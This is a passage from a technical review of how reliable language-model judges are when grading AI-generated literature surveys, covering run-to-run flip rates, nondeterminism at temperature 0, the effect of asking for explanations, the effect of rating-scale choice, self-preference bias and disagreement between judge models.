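SurveyX had the steadiest total but also the least steady sub-score. Its Writing Quality and Content Depth averages had standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.21, but their movements largely offset each other, so the total hardly changed.

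For AutoSurvey and DeepSurvey, the totals vary six or seven times as much here as in the stability test. One possible reason is that the main runs regenerated the surveys, which would add the writing system's variation to the judge's. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they did, but they write that they scored each survey over several "evaluation rounds" and averaged the results, which sounds like re-scoring. Their citation counts also suggest that they generated only one survey per topic. They count 2,105 citations across all the surveys DeepSurvey generated for the main comparison, which would be 84 per survey if there was one per topic and only 28 if there were three. Elsewhere they report an average of 68 papers per survey, which makes 84 plausible.

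But re-scoring alone doesn't easily explain a spread this large. If the same judge had graded the same texts again, averages over 25 surveys should have varied less than averages over twelve. Either the judge was much noisier in use than in the stability test, or the runs included some newly generated text. In both cases, the larger figures are safer for comparing systems. With three runs per system, Welch's t-test gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.49 for DeepSurvey's lead over SurveyForge, so the lead probably isn't run-to-run noise, but its size is uncertain. The interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of topics.

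Yang and colleagues support the same conclusion with Hedges' g, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. But their values of g don't match the table of runs. For Core Quality, they report a lead of 0.25 over SurveyForge and a g of 0.29, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The run-to-run standard deviations are only 0.13 and 0.05. They probably calculated g from the variation among surveys, in which case it doesn't directly measure run-to-run noise.

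### Repeated grading of shorter texts

Four studies of shorter texts report how often a judge changes its verdict on a single item, which Yang and colleagues' averages cannot show. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) reports the most reassuring result. Biskupski and Kleber combined twelve models with three judging prompts and had each combination judge 534 items five times at temperature 0. Most items were a chatbot's answer to a prompt, and the judge chose between two labels, such as "harmful" and "not harmful". Agreement across the five runs was at least 95.54% for every combination. The judging prompt made almost no difference, and small models such as Gemma 2 9B were slightly more consistent than large ones such as GPT-4o.

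These judgements were fairly easy, whereas two surveys of similar quality are harder to judge. Biskupski and Kleber had already dropped the weaker models, and the best remaining model matched the human labels with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, studied closer comparisons. Ten models answered the questions in three standard chatbot benchmarks, and four judges graded the stored answers ten times each. Ayyagari set the temperature to 0 and kept each judge at one version, which developers call pinning. In Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. In MT-Bench, it scores each answer from 1 to 10. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree on an item, averaged over all items. For MT-Bench, two runs disagree if they differ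 on which of two models scored higher or on whether the models tied.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Flip rate, MT-Bench (first turn) | Mean MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |

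Gemini's flip rate of about 5% is close to the disagreement of at most 4.5% among Biskupski and Kleber's least consistent judges. Biskupski and Kleber describe that level as great reliability, while Ayyagari presents a similar level as a problem for leaderboards. Both descriptions are defensible because the flips are concentrated in a minority of items. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

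The differences between judges may come partly from how the test was set up. Ayyagari did not switch off caching, so the cloud service may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of a new one. Reused answers would lower the flip rates and could explain some of Haiku's steadiness. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the service allowed.

Flip rates are higher with normal sampling. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict. The median was much lower, 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because each judge almost always gave the same verdict on many questions and was badly split on a few. On eight of the 29 questions, more than a fifth of each judge's verdicts differed from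 its majority verdict.

Yagubyan's flip rate is not comparable with Ayyagari's. If a judge prefers A in nine runs out of ten, Yagubyan's flip rate is 10%, but two randomly chosen runs would disagree 18% of the time. The gap between the two studies is therefore larger than it looks from the percentages. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers from trial to trial, so some of the flips may reflect position bias instead of instability.

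The same judges scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 10, also 50 times. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and this noise made up 45% of the total variance in the scores. The average difference between the two answers to a question was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so scoring each answer once gives almost no information about the difference between them.

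*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports the least consistent grading. It ran three open models three times each with identical settings and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha. On one task, deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. On 761 chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, where the judge had to choose the better of two models or declare a tie, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations.

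Stability also varied with the criterion. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent on fluency. This may be partly because most modern summaries are fluent, and alpha, like kappa, falls when one label dominates. Still, it is a reason to report stability for each sub-score as well as the total.

These texts were all far shorter than a survey, and most of the judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the studies don't establish what flip rate to expect from a current model grading 20,000 words. They show that the rate depends heavily on the judge, the sampling settings and how close the comparison is, so developers have to measure it for their own judge and texts.

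### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Without random draws, the same prompt should produce the same text every time, provided that the computer calculates exactly the same probabilities, which it often doesn't do on shared cloud hardware.

The best-known reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000.4, which it rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1000.8, which it rounds to 1001. Real hardware is far more precise, but a language model performs billions of such additions. Cloud services process requests from many users in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers.

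Ayyagari lists two further causes from earlier research. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. Other users' requests in the same batch can affect which sub-networks are used. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware, which may round numbers differently.

The resulting differences in probability are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict has many more chances to diverge, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. One different word near the start can lead to a different argument and a different verdict.

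These mechanisms are well known, but none of the four studies tested which of them caused the flips. Biskupski and Kleber hypothesize that mixtures of experts might explain why commercial models were less consistent. Yagubyan found that setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and attributes the remaining flips to the provider's hardware and software. If the order of the answers was still random in that test, position bias could also explain some of them.

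It isn't clear that temperature 0 is the best setting anyway. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary task, switching off sampling gave slightly lower accuracy against human labels than an average sampled run did. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs gave the best results for all three judges:

| Judge | One sampled run (average) | No sampling | Majority of three sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
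| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on consistent summaries with the accuracy on inconsistent ones. The gains are small but make sense, because taking several samples shows when a judge's answers vary.

### Why averages hold still while verdicts flip

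Llama's verdicts in that task were close to arbitrary on many items, with an alpha of 0.33. Yet the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was only about two percentage points. Similarly, about 25 of Gemini's 500 Arena-Hard verdicts on each model changed between any two of Ayyagari's runs, but no model went from winning to losing overall against the reference. The same three models ranked highest in all ten runs.

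Win rates over many prompts move little because flips go in both directions and mostly cancel. For a win-or-loss verdict, the variance due to the judge is half the flip rate, or about 0.025 for Gemini. If flips on different prompts are independent, the standard deviation of a win rate over 500 prompts is √(0.025/500), or 0.7 percentage points. At the same flip rate, it would be 3.1 points over 25 topics, the number in the DeepSurvey comparison, and 6.4 points over six topics. Averaging therefore reduces this noise much less in survey evaluations than in chatbot leaderboards.

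Rubrics with many sub-scores give somewhat more stable overall scores. Even if every grade in DeepSurvey's stability test had been as noisy as the scores in Yagubyan's study, the average of 48 independent grades would have had a coefficient of variation (CV) of only about 1%.

Averaging has limits when systems are close. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs, because several models had nearly equal win rates. Ayyagari also tested how many of the nine neighbouring pairs in each ranking of ten models were too close to separate statistically. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, there were six such pairs, and removing the judge's noise from the calculation did not change that number. For the other judges, the noise added at most one pair. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of prompts, so a different set of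 500 questions would have changed the ranking more than a second round of grading.

Repetition does not correct a judge's settled preferences either. Ayyagari drew up 15 expected results, such as a newer version of a model beating an older one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that graded them. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked about eight of the 45 pairs of models in opposite order, and Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 about 13. Gemini was also the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. It may favour its own answers, or the judges may have differed in how they penalised the roughly 13% of Arena-Hard answers that a length limit had cut off. Yagubyan's two judges, both from OpenAI, preferred the same answer on only 22 of 29 questions (a kappa of 0.51), even after 50 votes each. Rewording the prompt changed the majority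 verdict in five of 20 cases.

### How many repeats are enough

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and Yagubyan at least ten. Yagubyan suggests 20 for published comparisons and 50 for leaderboards or decisions about releasing a model. The numbers differ partly because the two studies aim to estimate different things.

Yagubyan's recommendation is about single verdicts. One run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs were enough to match it 90% of the time, and eleven were enough for 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%. More voting is probably the wrong remedy for those questions. If a judge prefers A in 26 runs and B in 24, the majority is due to chance, and a tie is the more accurate result.

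Estimating a judge's overall flip rate takes fewer runs than estimating the flip rate for a single item, because every item contributes to the overall estimate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs in early experiments, found that alpha hardly changed, and settled on three. Even five runs give little information about any one item. Ayyagari points out that a model that loses all five comparisons on a prompt could still have a true win probability above 40%.

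For ranking systems, extra topics usually help more than extra runs. If a system wins about half of its comparisons, the variance of a single verdict is 0.25, and a judge with Gemini's flip rate contributes only a tenth of that. Grading every comparison ten times would reduce the standard error of the win rate by less than 5%, while doubling the number of topics would reduce it by 29%. New topics require new surveys, but these are affordable at DeepSurvey's cost of about 47 cents each. Repeated grading helps more when the judge is noisier or when the score of a particular survey matters, for example when a system generates several drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one.

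## Whether asking for an explanation changes reliability

When Yang and colleagues asked their judges for explanations in the stability test, the coefficient of variation (CV) of the total score rose by about three quarters for GPT and quadrupled for MiMo, from 0.244% to 1.03%. They concluded that explanations introduce "substantial additional variance that undermines scoring consistency" and left explanations out of their main evaluation.

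An explanation can show a developer why a survey lost points or that the judge misread it. Omitting them for the sake of reliability makes sense only if explanations make scores less reliable.

### One result behind the average

Yang and colleagues also published the CV for each group of sub-scores:

| Surveys and score | GPT, score only | GPT, with explanation | MiMo, score only | MiMo, with explanation |
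|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey, Core Quality | 0.289% | 1.014% | 0.875% | 0.285% |
| AutoSurvey, Writing Quality | 0.255% | 0.394% | 0.404% | 0.515% |
| AutoSurvey, Content Depth | 0.379% | 0.748% | 0.537% | 0.152% |
| DeepSurvey, Core Quality | 0.781% | 0.765% | 0.306% | 2.994% |
| DeepSurvey, Writing Quality | 0.147% | 0.302% | 0.565% | 0.573% |
| DeepSurvey, Content Depth | 0.511% | 0.481% | 0.927% | 0.000% |

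The score-only prompt gave steadier scores in four of the six rows for the GPT judge. For MiMo, each prompt gave steadier scores in three rows. Including the two total scores raises the score-only prompt's count to six of eight for GPT and four of eight for MiMo, but the totals are weighted averages of the same groups, so they aren't separate evidence.

MiMo's large headline gap comes from one result, the 2.994% for Core Quality on DeepSurvey's surveys. Under the older weights that the test probably used, Core Quality accounts for 0.25 of the 0.267 points by which the total varied. If Core Quality had not varied, the total's CV would have been about 0.12%, and the headline figure for MiMo with explanations would have been about 0.18%, lower than the figure for the score-only prompt.

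This result counts against explanations, because a prompt that occasionally produces a large swing is a worse prompt, but it is only one swing. Each configuration probably had three runs, which is too few to estimate spread well. With three runs each, if two prompts are equally noisy and the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that their standard deviations differ by a factor of r or more is 2/(1 + r²). The chance is 20% for a factor of three, and GPT's largest gap was a factor of 3.6. For the MiMo outlier, the standard deviations were 0.208 and 0.024, a factor of 8.7, which has a chance of 2.6%. But the table contains twelve comparisons of group scores, and if they were independent, at least one gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if explanations made no difference.

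The averages also don't show how individual grades changed in those runs. If the judge graded twelve surveys, the change in the Core Quality average equals a total of 20 points across 48 grades. One survey could have lost five points on each of its four sub-scores, which would suggest a problem with that text, or 20 grades could have changed by one point each, which would suggest a noisier judge.

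Asking for explanations also changed the average scores, and for MiMo this change was larger than the run-to-run noise. Judging by the published figures, MiMo's average Core Quality score for DeepSurvey's surveys fell from about 7.8 with the score-only prompt to 6.9 with explanations, while its average for AutoSurvey's surveys rose from about 8.2 to 8.4. AutoSurvey's lead therefore grew from roughly 0.4 points to 1.5. With GPT, explanations raised both systems' averages by 0.2 or 0.3 points.

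Repeated grading can't show which of MiMo's two sets of scores is closer to what experts would say. That requires measuring agreement with experts separately for each prompt. Yang and colleagues don't break down their judge's kappa with experts by prompt, so they chose the prompt for its stability without showing that it was also more valid. Since they already have the experts' verdicts, they could run the other prompt on the same surveys and compute a second kappa without further expert work.

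### How an explanation can move a score

A language model writes from left to right. A judge that explains first therefore draws an explanation, e, and then a score, z, that depends on it. The variance of the score has two parts:

Var(z) = E[Var(z | e)] + Var(E[z | e])

The first part of the variance is the uncertainty left after the judge writes its explanation. The second is the variation caused by different explanations leading to different scores. Suppose a judge focuses on a survey's thin treatment of rival methods in half of its runs and gives it a 6, and focuses on the clear taxonomy in the other half and gives it an 8. The variance is 1, all of it in the second part. A score-only judge that gives the same survey a 7 in 60% of runs, and a 6 or an 8 in 20% each, has a variance of 0.4.

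Explanations can also make scores steadier. If a judge must check whether a survey names specific open problems, most of its explanations will list the same problems and lead to the same score. Without an explanation, the judge may be choosing a score at random. The formula is consistent with either outcome, so experiments are needed to show which is more common.

The order of the score and the explanation also matters. An explanation written after a score cannot change that score, although the request for one is still in the prompt and may affect how the judge scores. If one reply contains several sub-scores, the explanation for the first also comes before the second score and could influence it. Yang and colleagues say only that their prompt requires a score with an explanation, which could mean either order.

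Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they work through a problem at length before writing the visible reply. A score-only prompt removes the visible explanation but not this reasoning, which can also vary between runs.

Early work on LLM judges differed on whether to ask for an explanation. G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, had GPT-4 write a list of evaluation steps and then give each text a score without explaining it. Later that year, Chiang and Lee reported in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* that ChatGPT's ratings correlated better with human ratings when the prompt asked for an explanation than when it allowed only a number. This held even when the explanation followed the rating. In that case the explanation came too late to affect the rating, so the request itself must have changed how the model scored.

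### Tests that change the prompt and hold the texts fixed

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) measured both stability and agreement with people. They had GPT-4o score answers from BIGGEN-Bench, which covers nine kinds of task, on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge scored each answer five times, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. The table shows how consistent the five scores were (Krippendorff's alpha) and how well their average correlated with human ratings.

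| Material in the prompt | Consistency, score only | Consistency, reasoning first | Correlation with people, score only | Correlation with people, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Rubric | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer | 0.818 | 0.909 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Reasoning made the judge's scores steadier and brought them closer to human ratings when the judge had no rubric, but it made almost no difference when the judge had one. A likely reason is that reasoning helps the judge decide what to look at, and a rubric already specifies that.

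Most survey judges have a detailed rubric and no reference, as in the second row. With this setup, reasoning before scoring can make scores much steadier on some material, though the second row alone would suggest that explanations are harmless but unnecessary. When Yamauchi and colleagues ran the same test on EvalBiasBench, which contains a mix of correct and biased answers, the judge that reasoned first had an alpha of 0.869 without a reference, compared with 0.647 for the score-only judge.

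Averaging repeated scores improved agreement with human ratings more than reasoning did, at least when the judge had both a rubric and a reference. With or without reasoning, a single score generated without sampling had a correlation of about 0.635 with human ratings, while the average of five sampled scores reached about 0.665. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging several score-only gradings, partly because they are cheap. But omitting the explanation saves little money when grading surveys, because the judge reads almost 29,000 tokens and writes only a few hundred.

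In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) found a much larger effect on stability, in the same direction as Yang and colleagues. Yorke used GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 to compare two models' stored answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. GPT-4.1 does not deliberate before answering unless prompted to. Arena-Hard's standard instructions tell the judge to write its own answer, discuss both models' answers and then give a verdict. A label-only version asks for just the verdict. Yorke also tried both formats with criteria that put accuracy first. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts to get a win, a loss or a tie.

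| Judge's instructions | Outcomes that changed on a rerun | Outcomes that differed from the standard setup | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard criteria, reasoning first | 21.2% | | 18.5% |
| Standard criteria, label only | 5.6% | 41.6% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy criteria, reasoning first | 19.3% | 26.9% | 21.1% |
| Accuracy criteria, label only | 2.0% | 46.6% | 52.7% |

The label-only judge was far steadier across reruns, but under the standard criteria its verdicts differed from those of the judge asked for reasoning on 41.6% of prompts. Rerunning the same format changed the verdict on 13.4% of prompts, averaged across the two formats, so the change of instructions accounts for the other 28.2 percentage points. By the same calculation, switching to the accuracy criteria while keeping the reasoning added only 6.7 points.

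Most of these changes were from a winner to a tie, and only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The label-only setup is still more consistent after correcting for chance agreement, so the extra ties do not explain its consistency. If wins and losses were about equally common, kappa between two runs would be roughly 0.67 for the standard setup and 0.91 for the label-only one.

However, the ties may make the judge less useful. In this study, a tie means the verdicts from the two orders average to zero, so some ties may occur because the judge preferred whichever answer came first in both orders. Such verdicts are stable but contain no information about the answers.

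Yorke warns that the label-only version of the standard instructions omits the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and corrects mistakes, as well as the reasoning. The two versions with accuracy criteria make a cleaner comparison because they differ in little besides the reasoning. They show the same pattern, with changes on a rerun falling from 19.3% to 2.0% and ties rising from 21.1% to 52.7%. Reasoning itself is therefore the most likely cause of most of the difference.

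The study had no human verdicts on these prompts, so it can't show which format is more accurate. One programming prompt came with three worked examples, so Yorke could test both models' programs on them. In an earlier round, the standard judge had decisively preferred the program that failed all three examples to the one that passed them all. A repeat three months later reversed the verdict. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a judge can write out its reasoning and still miss a plain error.

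Differences in sampling probably explain much of the conflict between these two studies. Yamauchi and colleagues measured the consistency of sampled scores, which reveal a score-only judge's uncertainty. Yorke used temperature 0, which hides that uncertainty when the judge writes only a label, but hides less of it when the judge writes an analysis first. Yorke also chose two models of nearly equal strength, so many comparisons were close. Yang and colleagues list no temperature for their judge, so it is hard to say which study their result resembles.

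For reasoning models, the nearest evidence comes from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026). Ten such models judged whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were correct, at low or medium reasoning effort. Changing the effort level altered accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points and reversed 2.0% of verdicts. It reversed 13.5% of verdicts on the 47 answers where the judges disagreed most. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not compare these figures with reruns at the same effort level, so the reversals may be ordinary run-to-run noise.

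This is weak evidence about surveys, which have no answer key. The judges were given the correct answer and were right 96.5% of the time, so extra deliberation could improve little. Both effort settings also left reasoning on.

In their test of longer prompts, the longest version included a step-by-step procedure and more examples. It hardly changed accuracy, but the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the judges had become stricter. MiMo's lower Core Quality scores for DeepSurvey's surveys could be a similar effect, though its scores for AutoSurvey's surveys did not fall.

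### Changing only the numbers on the scale

The range of a rating scale also affects scores. Li and colleagues compared students with language models on three scales, asking the models for only a number and turning off their reasoning modes. The intraclass correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10.

On news summaries, agreement was higher with the 0-to-5 scale (0.582) than with the 0-to-10 scale (0.463). On open-ended chatbot answers, it was lower with the 0-to-5 scale (0.517) than with the 0-to-10 scale (0.570). Each figure comes from only 25 texts, so both differences are uncertain.

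Li and colleagues also measured how well each model's scores on one scale correlated with its scores on the others. The correlation averaged 0.95 for judgments of toxic language but 0.74 for the chatbot answers. The models ran at temperature 1, so some of the mismatch is random variation. In a separate test of two models, changing the temperature affected agreement with the students less than changing the scale did.

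In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen scoring scales with GPT-5-mini as the judge, keeping the answers and criteria fixed. They converted every score to a 0-to-100 range and compared it with the score on a 0-to-5 scale. Across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than ten points and 5.7% by more than twenty. The choice of scale affected scores more on tasks that call for judgment than on tasks with checkable answers. On WritingBench, their closest benchmark to survey writing, 20.7% of scores differed by more than ten points.

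Some of this movement is probably noise too. Two of their experiments used a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. On the Arena-Hard prompts, that scale moved 28.8% of scores by more than ten points in one experiment and 13.8% in the other. Either the judge's scores vary a great deal from run to run or the experiments differed in some other way. A rerun on the 0-to-5 scale would show how much of the 14.2% is due to the scale. The largest effects also came from scales that nobody would choose for a survey. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores moved by more than ten points, compared with 16.0% on a scale from 6 to 7.

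For ordinary scales, the number of steps may matter as much as the range. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people and models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. On scales from 0 to 1 (with decimals) and from 0 to 100, the models' ratings differed from the human average by 0.44 points after conversion to a seven-point scale. On two scales with seven whole-number steps, the difference was 0.55. This is compatible with the good result for Li and colleagues' 0-to-5 scale, because their raters could use fractions on every scale.

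The labels on a scale can matter too. On one seven-step scale, which ran from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models read 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Longer prompts that defined each score reduced the problem.

However, Yamauchi and colleagues found the highest correlation with human ratings when the rubric described only the scores 1 and 5. Adding descriptions for 2, 3 and 4 made little difference. If this finding holds for surveys, most of the text in DeepSurvey's rubric, which describes all ten levels of every sub-score, may contribute little to the judge's accuracy.

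Even so, a 0-to-5 scale isn't the obvious choice for surveys, because their scores already crowd the top of a five-point scale. On Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini's average was 97.4% of the maximum on a 0-to-5 scale and 93.3% on a 0-to-10 scale, so the longer scale left more room to separate strong answers. Allowing half points on the shorter scale would give it as many steps as whole numbers from 0 to 10. A developer could compare the two scales by grading the same surveys twice on each and checking the scores against expert verdicts.

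## Changing the judge model: errors that repetition does not show

Repeated grading cannot reveal a judge's constant errors, such as scoring every survey one point too high. A simple model of a single score shows why:

score = quality + severity + judge-text error + noise

Severity is the judge's general tendency to score high or low. Judge-text error is a particular judge's mistake about a particular text. Only the noise changes from run to run. Averaging k runs divides the noise variance by k but does not reduce the other two errors.

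A judge's severity cancels out when the same judge grades all the systems being compared, but errors that depend on how it responds to a particular text don't. Some of these errors come from the halo effect, in which one impression affects every sub-score. For example, a judge might give a fluently written survey higher marks for rigour and critical analysis in every run. Others come from self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or model family. Other models differ in severity and preferences, so changing the judge can reveal errors that don't show up when the same judge is run repeatedly.

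### Four judges for DeepSurvey

Yang and colleagues supplemented their main judge, MiMo-V2.5, with three others. The table gives total scores, with ranks in parentheses.

| System | MiMo-V2.5 (main judge) | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurvey | 8.341 (1) | 7.982 (1) | 8.887 (1) | 8.676 (1) |
| SurveyForge | 8.071 (2) | 7.529 (3) | 8.158 (2) | 8.101 (3) |
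| AutoSurvey | 7.958 (3) | 7.633 (2) | 6.967 (4) | 8.483 (2) |
| SurveyX | 6.993 (4) | 5.887 (5) | 5.747 (5) | 7.244 (5) |
| LiRA | 5.687 (5) | 7.236 (4) | 7.344 (3) | 8.004 (4) |

DeepSurvey ranks first with every judge, and Yang and colleagues say that their conclusions stay the same, but the rankings below first place depend on the judge. AutoSurvey scores 0.38 points above SurveyForge with MiMo-V2-Flash but 1.19 points below it with Gemini-3-Flash. A difference in severity alone can't explain this reversal, because it would shift both systems' scores by the same amount. Ayyagari's judges also ranked some chatbots in different orders, even after ten runs each.

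LiRA's score changes the most, from 5.687 with the main judge to 8.004 with MiMo-V2-Flash. Relevance and comprehensiveness account for 1.33 of those 2.32 points. The main judge gave LiRA 1.4 for relevance and 2.6 for comprehensiveness, while MiMo-V2-Flash gave it 8.5 and 8.6. The main judge also gave LiRA 8.4 for organization, which suggests that it graded well-organized surveys about the wrong subject. The two judges probably graded different surveys, since two models from the same developer are unlikely to disagree this much about whether a survey is on topic.

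The published numbers support this explanation. DeepSurvey's total and group scores with MiMo-V2-Flash are identical to those in an ablation, a test that removes parts of the system to see what they contribute. Yang and colleagues say that MiMo-V2-Flash wrote the surveys in that ablation, while MiMo-V2.5 wrote those in the main comparison. The whole MiMo-V2-Flash column also matches the main results in the paper's first version, from May 2026.

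The averages in that version are consistent with 15 surveys each for DeepSurvey and SurveyX, 12 each for AutoSurvey and SurveyForge, and 11 for LiRA, while the current main comparison has 25 topics. The GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash averages also fit smaller sets. For example, GPT-5-mini's average Core Quality score for LiRA is 7.659. This matches 337/44, the average of 44 whole-number grades, or four sub-scores for each of 11 surveys. Whole-number grades on 25 surveys cannot produce that average, even over three runs.

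So the three supplementary judges probably graded an older, smaller set of surveys than the main judge did, and LiRA's jump is poor evidence of a judge effect. MiMo-V2-Flash could also give very low scores. When Yang and colleagues removed DeepSurvey's literature search in the May version, this judge gave the resulting surveys only 3.6 for Core Quality.

Comparisons among the three supplementary judges are safer, although the systems may not all have covered the same topics. With these judges, DeepSurvey leads by 0.19 to 0.73 points and SurveyX is always last. Grading the existing surveys with all four judges would give a much clearer answer without requiring any new surveys.

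The choice of judge also affects citation scores. Citation precision is the share of references that the judge considers relevant to the claims they are cited for. SurveyForge's precision is 0.420 with GPT-5-mini and 0.273 with Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSurvey's is 0.560 and 0.475, respectively. The judges' standards differ considerably even on the seemingly factual question of whether a paper supports a claim.

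### When the judge and the writer are the same model

In the main comparison, MiMo-V2.5 both wrote the surveys and judged them, which raises the objection that it may favor its own prose. Yang and colleagues point out that all five systems used MiMo-V2.5 as the generator, so they should all benefit from any such preference. This is a good answer to the simplest form of the objection. As a further check, they added judges from other model families.

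But they may not benefit equally. In DeepSurvey, a reviewer assesses drafts and a reviser edits them over several rounds. Both run on the model that later acts as judge, so the revisions could favor text that this model scores highly. Removing this refinement stage lowers DeepSurvey's total from 8.341 to 7.885, a larger difference than its lead over SurveyForge.

Two results suggest that the improvement is at least partly real. First, a panel of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models also scored the drafts higher after refinement, on all four criteria that Yang and colleagues tested. Second, DeepSurvey's lead over the next system is larger with GPT-5-mini (0.35) and Gemini-3-Flash (0.73) than with either MiMo judge (0.27 and 0.19). If the MiMo judges preferred prose refined by MiMo, the opposite would be expected. This second result is weaker than it looks, however, because the sets of surveys differ.

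Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that ranks its own model's answers first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, therefore compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, including Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

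Hiding model names reduced this bias by only about 8%. Removing a system's name from a survey is therefore unlikely to reduce the bias much, because the judge seems to respond to the text itself.

Switching to another model from the same family may not help either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports a preference of about the same size for answers from the judge's family, but that figure includes judges scoring their own answers, so it doesn't show whether sibling models share the preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this problem by never letting a judge score its own outputs, so it measures only preference for other models in the judge's family. It also discusses earlier evidence that simple comparisons can make a preference for better answers look like bias.

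Not every judge favours its own model family, and the preference can be small. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large models compared feedback written by smaller models. The Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points relative to the other judges, but the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family.

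Self-preference may be worse for longer outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) divided each of twelve judges' own outputs into four groups by length. Self-preference grew with length on both HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, plausibly because longer outputs are harder to check and so the judge's taste has more influence on the grade.

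One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges favour text they find predictable. The same study found that judges still favoured their own outputs among only the most predictable texts, strongly on LiveCodeBench but barely on HealthBench. The bias was stronger for outputs that judges recognised as their own.

These answers, programs and comments are much shorter than a 20,000-word survey, so applying the length result to surveys is an extrapolation. It is most worrying when a judge compares texts by different authors, such as generated and human-written surveys. *LitReview Arena*, for example, reports that a judge was biased against human drafts.

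### How much of the error belongs to the judge

Separating severity from noise requires several judges to grade the same texts several times. Sunkavalli (2026) did this with student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixing the hypotheses and analyses in advance. Twelve models from four providers each scored 977 essays three times. The essays were written in Portuguese as practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and each receives up to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a maximum of 1,000.

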